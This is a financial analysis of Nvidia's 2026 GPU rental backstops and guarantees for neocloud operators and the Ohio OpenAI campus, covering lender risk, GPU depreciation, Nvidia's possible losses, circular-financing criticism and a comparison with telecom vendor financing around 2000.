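If Nvidia guarantees rent on 60% of the GPUs and the rest sit idle, the neocloud can't repay its loan even though Nvidia pays everything it promised. A careful bank would count only the guaranteed rent and lend less than half as much. The loan would be safer, but shareholders would have to put in much more money at the start.

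A neocloud that falls short has to spend its cash or ask its shareholders for more. If they refuse and it goes bankrupt, its shareholders will probably lose everything and its unsecured lenders will probably lose a good deal. A bank with a claim on the GPUs is in a better position, although it would be selling them when demand was low. It might prefer to bring in another company to run them and keep collecting rent from Nvidia. Nvidia hasn't said whether its guarantee would pass to a new operator.

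### What the guarantee leaves out

The neocloud bears the cost if a data centre opens late. Nvidia's commitments take effect only once the neocloud has secured funding for its equipment and the data centre is running, according to inews24's *엔비디아, AI 투자 '옥석 가리기'* (2026), a South Korean report on Nvidia's November earnings call. If 40,000 GPUs started three months late, the neocloud would miss about $320 million of rent at the first-year backstop price of $3.68 per GPU-hour. On the figures above, it would also owe its lender nearly $120 million for those months. Lenders often defer repayments during construction, but interest still builds up.

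The published terms also don't mention GPUs that break down. Customers don't normally pay for machines they can't use, so Nvidia would presumably pay only for those that work. If a cooling fault kept a tenth of the 40,000 GPUs out of service for a year, the neocloud would lose about $83 million of guaranteed rent, though insurance might cover some of the loss. Higher electricity prices would also hurt the neocloud, because the backstop price is fixed in advance and doesn't appear to rise with costs.

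The guarantee will also end before some of the neocloud's other obligations do. A neocloud with a six-year guarantee and a 15-year data-centre lease would still owe nine years of rent when the guarantee expires. At an illustrative $1.8 million per megawatt a year, rent on a 72-megawatt site would be about $130 million a year, or nearly $1.2 billion over those nine years. The loan should be repaid by the time the guarantee ends, but the neocloud will need new GPUs, and probably a new loan, to fill the building. If demand is weak at that point, Nvidia may not offer another guarantee.

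### How new GPUs affect old ones

On the August call, Kress told investors that Vera Rubin delivered 30 times the throughput per megawatt of Grace Blackwell Ultra, at one thirty-fifth the cost per token. Grace Blackwell Ultra is the generation Sharon AI is due to install in 2027. If the cost figure held for every kind of work, a GPU that rented for $6.75 an hour would have to rent for about 19 cents an hour to compete.

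Nothing like that has happened so far. Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin in August, and the B200 indices that Sizov tracked were still rising in early December. Customers who can't get a new GPU will still pay for an old one. Kress's multiples presumably also come from workloads that suit Vera Rubin especially well.

New GPUs would push down rents for old ones more if customers could easily get either. If a new GPU rents for $9 an hour and does five times as much work as an old one, a customer would pay at most $1.80 an hour for the old one, even if it worked as well as on the day it was installed. Rents can't stay below running costs for long, because owners would switch the machines off. After the assumed running cost of $0.60 an hour, the old GPU would still bring in up to $1.20, but the loan needs $1.35.

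A shortage of electricity can make old GPUs even less valuable. An operator that can't get more power may replace working GPUs with new ones that would earn more from the same power. If many operators did this at once, they would put a lot of used GPUs up for sale.

Nvidia plans a new generation of GPUs each year, so these pressures will recur several times during a six-year backstop. The falling backstop price allows for some of this pressure, but Nvidia had to agree on it before anyone knew how good the later GPUs would be. An unusually good new GPU would therefore increase Nvidia's sales but also make it more likely that Nvidia has to rent old ones under the backstop.

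### What would Nvidia lose?

Guaranteeing 40,000 GPUs at an average of $2.36 per GPU-hour for six years would commit Nvidia to about $5 billion, or $827 million a year. If every customer left and Nvidia could rent the GPUs to someone else for only $1.50 an hour, it would recover $526 million a year and lose about $300 million a year, or $1.8 billion over the full six years. This assumes that Nvidia guaranteed every GPU and that its contracts allow it to rent them out.

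A slump soon after a data centre opens would cost Nvidia much more than one near the end of the contract, because the backstop price starts high. With a price of $3.68 in the first year and an average of about $2.10 afterwards, Nvidia would lose about $760 million in the first year and $210 million in each later one.

Nvidia's commitments under all its neocloud agreements came to $32 billion in October. If it lost about 36% of that, as in the example, the loss would be $11.7 billion, spread over several years. Technopolis News reported that Nvidia's net income for the October quarter alone was $64.9 billion.

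Lower GPU sales would cost Nvidia more. Its data-centre customers other than the hyperscalers spent $47.5 billion in the October quarter. If they cut their orders by 20%, Nvidia would lose $9.5 billion of revenue a quarter and, at July's 75% margin, about $7 billion of gross profit. The lost gross profit would exceed the whole $11.7 billion within five months. Nvidia would also stop receiving its revenue share from neoclouds whose rental prices had fallen below the backstop price, but that income is small by comparison.

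Nvidia has also committed to buying from its suppliers, especially memory makers. These commitments rose from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October, inews24 reported. Nvidia expected $267 billion of the July total to fall due by January 2029. On the August call, Kress said the commitments were essential to building enough products to meet demand. They are a sensible precaution in a shortage, but if customers wanted fewer GPUs, Nvidia might still have to pay for the parts, which could cost it far more than the neoclouds would.

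Nvidia's investments would probably lose value at the same time. Dina reports that Nvidia holds $99 billion of shares in companies that buy its chips. If those shares fell by a third, Nvidia would lose $33 billion, slightly more than its entire commitment to neoclouds, although it wouldn't have to pay that loss in cash.

### What the large totals count

Press reports combine Nvidia's commitments in different ways, so the totals vary enormously.

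| Reported figure | Date of the underlying figures | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $36 billion | July 2026 | Capacity Nvidia may have to pay for under its agreements with neoclouds |
| $20 billion | July 2026 | Leases of about 15 years that Nvidia expects to pass on to other companies |
| $3.5 billion | July 2026 | Guarantees of neoclouds' own data-centre leases |
| $105 billion | August 2026 | Guarantee for the Ohio campus where OpenAI will be the tenant |
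| More than $170 billion | July and August 2026 | The four amounts above, plus more than $7 billion invested in neoclouds |
| $32 billion | October 2026 | The neocloud agreements that stood at $36 billion in July |
| $118 billion | October 2026 | All guarantees, including $105 billion for Ohio |
| $540 billion | October 2026 | The $32 billion and $118 billion, plus $390 billion promised to suppliers |

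The figure of more than $170 billion comes from The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, published in October. It includes up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments and more than $7 billion in investments. The first four rows of the table add up to exactly $164.5 billion, so the total almost certainly includes Ohio. Without Ohio, it would be about $67 billion, and only $36 billion of that was for the neocloud agreements.

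Nvidia's guarantees rose by $9.5 billion between the two quarters, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Since the Ohio limit was still $105 billion, its other guarantees must have grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion. Some of the increase may be for large AI labs. In August, Kress said Nvidia would support the credit of a second, unnamed frontier lab for nearly 2 gigawatts of computing capacity. Nvidia's commitments under the neocloud agreements shrank while its guarantees grew.

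*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives the largest total, $540 billion. That matches the sum of the amounts in the last row, so nearly three-quarters of it is owed to suppliers. Tunguz's total in August was $581 billion, but it included $101 billion of shares that Nvidia already owned. None of these totals is a forecast of losses, and some overlap. For example, adding the $118 billion to the $170 billion would count Ohio twice.

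### The Ohio guarantee

The guarantee for the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio works differently from a neocloud's backstop. SB Energy, a data-centre developer, will own the buildings and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia has guaranteed that the buildings will keep a certain value. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, compares this to a car lease in which someone guarantees the car's value at the end of the lease.

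Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell the site. Nvidia then covers the shortfall, up to a total of $105 billion. For example, if the guaranteed value of one group of buildings were $20 billion and SB Energy could sell them for only $14 billion, Nvidia would owe $6 billion. OpenAI has agreed to repay anything Nvidia pays, but that promise would be worth much less if OpenAI were insolvent.

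Under a backstop, Nvidia pays when nobody else is renting a neocloud's guaranteed GPUs, even if the neocloud hasn't defaulted. Nvidia is therefore more likely to pay something on the backstops than in Ohio, but a single failure in Ohio could cost it far more.

The Ohio guarantee takes effect in stages as buildings become ready, beginning in the financial year that ends in January 2029. Nvidia's exposure then declines as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia hopes to sell about 1.5 million GPUs, worth $150–200 billion, for the site with each generation of equipment it installs there. It first considered a guarantee of $250 billion. Reuters' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang* (2026) gives the reduced figure as $120 billion, but Nvidia's filing sets the limit at $105 billion.

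### The circular-financing criticism

Critics worry that Nvidia's guarantees and investments are helping to pay for its own sales. Investors might then treat sales that depend on Nvidia's support as ordinary demand and expect them to continue. Peddie wrote in August that Nvidia's recent deals raised "real circular-financing concerns".

Critics also point to the time Nvidia takes to collect payment from customers, which rose from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter. Tunguz found that it had stayed between 43 and 46 days for the previous eight quarters. Customers' unpaid bills grew 64% in the July quarter, while Nvidia's revenue grew 18%. Tunguz expected Nvidia to extend more credit as it relied more on customers with weaker finances.

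But Nvidia attributed the rise to longer payment terms on large orders from investment-grade customers. If that is right, the rise is poor evidence that small neoclouds are buying GPUs on credit from Nvidia. Slower payment still leaves Nvidia with less cash. It was one reason, along with taxes, that cash from operations fell from $50.3 billion in the April quarter to $24.1 billion in the July quarter.

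Some investors became nervous during the summer. *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record* (Stan, 2026) reported that the cost of insuring Nvidia's debt had reached a record 0.82% a year, or $82,000 a year to protect $10 million of bonds. If bondholders could expect to recover 40% after a default, that price implies a roughly 1.4% chance of default each year, so investors still thought Nvidia was very unlikely to fail. Fortune (2026) also described Nvidia's financing role as a drag on its share price.

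### Is this like telecoms around 2000?

Around 2000, makers of telecoms equipment lent new phone and internet companies money to buy their products. Lucent, a large American manufacturer, had promised its customers about $8 billion of financing, roughly a quarter of its annual sales. It had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one customer, the wireless broadband company Winstar, which went bankrupt in April 2001. As more customers failed, Lucent lost money on its loans and had fewer companies to sell to. Its annual sales fell by more than half in two years.

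By the same measure, Nvidia's support for customers may be no smaller. Its $32 billion of neocloud commitments and $118 billion of guarantees come to about 35% of the revenue it expects for the financial year ending in January 2027, or about 11% without Ohio. These amounts are spread over many years, and Nvidia pays only if something goes wrong, whereas Lucent often supplied the cash.

Nvidia is also in much better financial health than Lucent, which was short of cash when its customers began to fail. Nvidia had $56.6 billion of cash and easily sold securities at the end of July, and it generated almost $70 billion of free cash flow in the first half of the financial year. Its neocloud commitments were no more than $8 billion in any year it itemised. That is well under half of its free cash flow in the July quarter alone, which was a weak quarter for cash flow.

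The way losses would spread resembles the telecoms case more closely. Failed telecoms companies' equipment was sold second-hand and competed with new equipment. GPUs repossessed from neoclouds could likewise compete with Nvidia's new ones. Many neoclouds also depend on the same customers and lenders, so they could get into trouble together, as the young telecoms companies did.

### How convincing are Nvidia's replies?

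Jensen Huang called the circular-financing criticism "ridiculous" in July. In August, Kress acknowledged that some people would call Nvidia's support of frontier labs circular financing, but said the labs' customers and usage were real and growing quickly. She also said Nvidia's risk was limited because its GPUs "can be redeployed to support other customers".

If one neocloud fails because of bad management or an unlucky choice of customers, another company could take over its GPUs, and in a shortage would probably want to. Finding such a company would be harder if demand fell everywhere, because other customers would also have more GPUs than they needed.

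Evidence of demand was strong for most of 2026. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* took high GPU rents as a sign that AI labs still couldn't get enough capacity, and its analyst was pleased with Nvidia's explanation of its guarantees. Rents would also have to fall a long way before Nvidia had to pay anything. In Nishball and colleagues' example, the price of a one-year GB300 rental would have to drop 45% from July's $6.75 to reach the first-year backstop price. But the reports of unsold servers in late November are a reason for caution.

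High rents don't settle the argument about circular financing, though, because some startups pay them with venture capital, which could dry up.

Nvidia's supporters can also point out that a guarantee may work best when nobody has to use it. Nvidia had made no payments under its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). But this is weak evidence about the risk, because the Ohio guarantee hadn't taken effect and no payments were due yet under the neocloud agreements, which Nvidia counts separately.

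### Stricter conditions under a new chief executive

On 12 November 2026 Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as chief executive. Kerravala reported that board chair Harvey Jones told investors Huang resigned after the disclosure of personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. Kress became interim chief executive and remained finance chief. The board didn't connect the change to Nvidia's financing deals, but two unnamed people told Reuters that Kress had resisted some of Huang's large investments. Technopolis News adds that she reportedly reduced the Ohio guarantee from $250 billion.

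Kress said on the 17 November earnings call that Nvidia's Ohio guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. Nvidia owes nothing if a project stalls before then. She described this as a clarification of existing terms rather than a new policy. Nvidia also said that some of its neocloud commitments could shrink or be cancelled, according to inews24.

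Kress also said Nvidia was taking "a very strong look" at which companies it would want to help with financing, and would examine the soundness of each company and its plans. She didn't publish a minimum size, a credit rating or a list of requirements.

The conditions she described reduce the risk that Nvidia will pay for a data centre that is never finished, but not the risk that a finished one will have no customers. A neocloud can meet every condition in 2027 and lose its tenants in 2029, and Nvidia would then have to pay the agreed rent.

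Small neoclouds could struggle to meet the conditions, because they have to pay for a site, power and equipment deposits before the loan or guarantee takes effect. Those payments are easier for a company with cash or a rich shareholder than for a new one. Firmus already had a partnership with Nvidia, but was still looking to it for more money after its flotation failed.

A neocloud that Nvidia turned down would pay much more to borrow. On a $1 billion loan, paying the 15% that CoreWeave's bonds yielded in October, instead of an assumed 7% with Nvidia's backing, would add $80 million a year in interest. Lenders might also take Nvidia's refusal as a bad sign. The companies Nvidia accepted would have fewer competitors, and their lenders could be a little more confident that Nvidia had checked their plans.

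The timing also makes stricter selection harder on small neoclouds. Nvidia announced its stricter approach less than a month after neoclouds' shares and bonds fell sharply. The Information compared Nvidia to "a central bank" for companies that expand the market for its chips beyond the tech giants, but a central bank is supposed to lend to sound banks when others are afraid to. If Nvidia also becomes stricter in a real slump, sound neoclouds with loans due for renewal could fail alongside weak ones.
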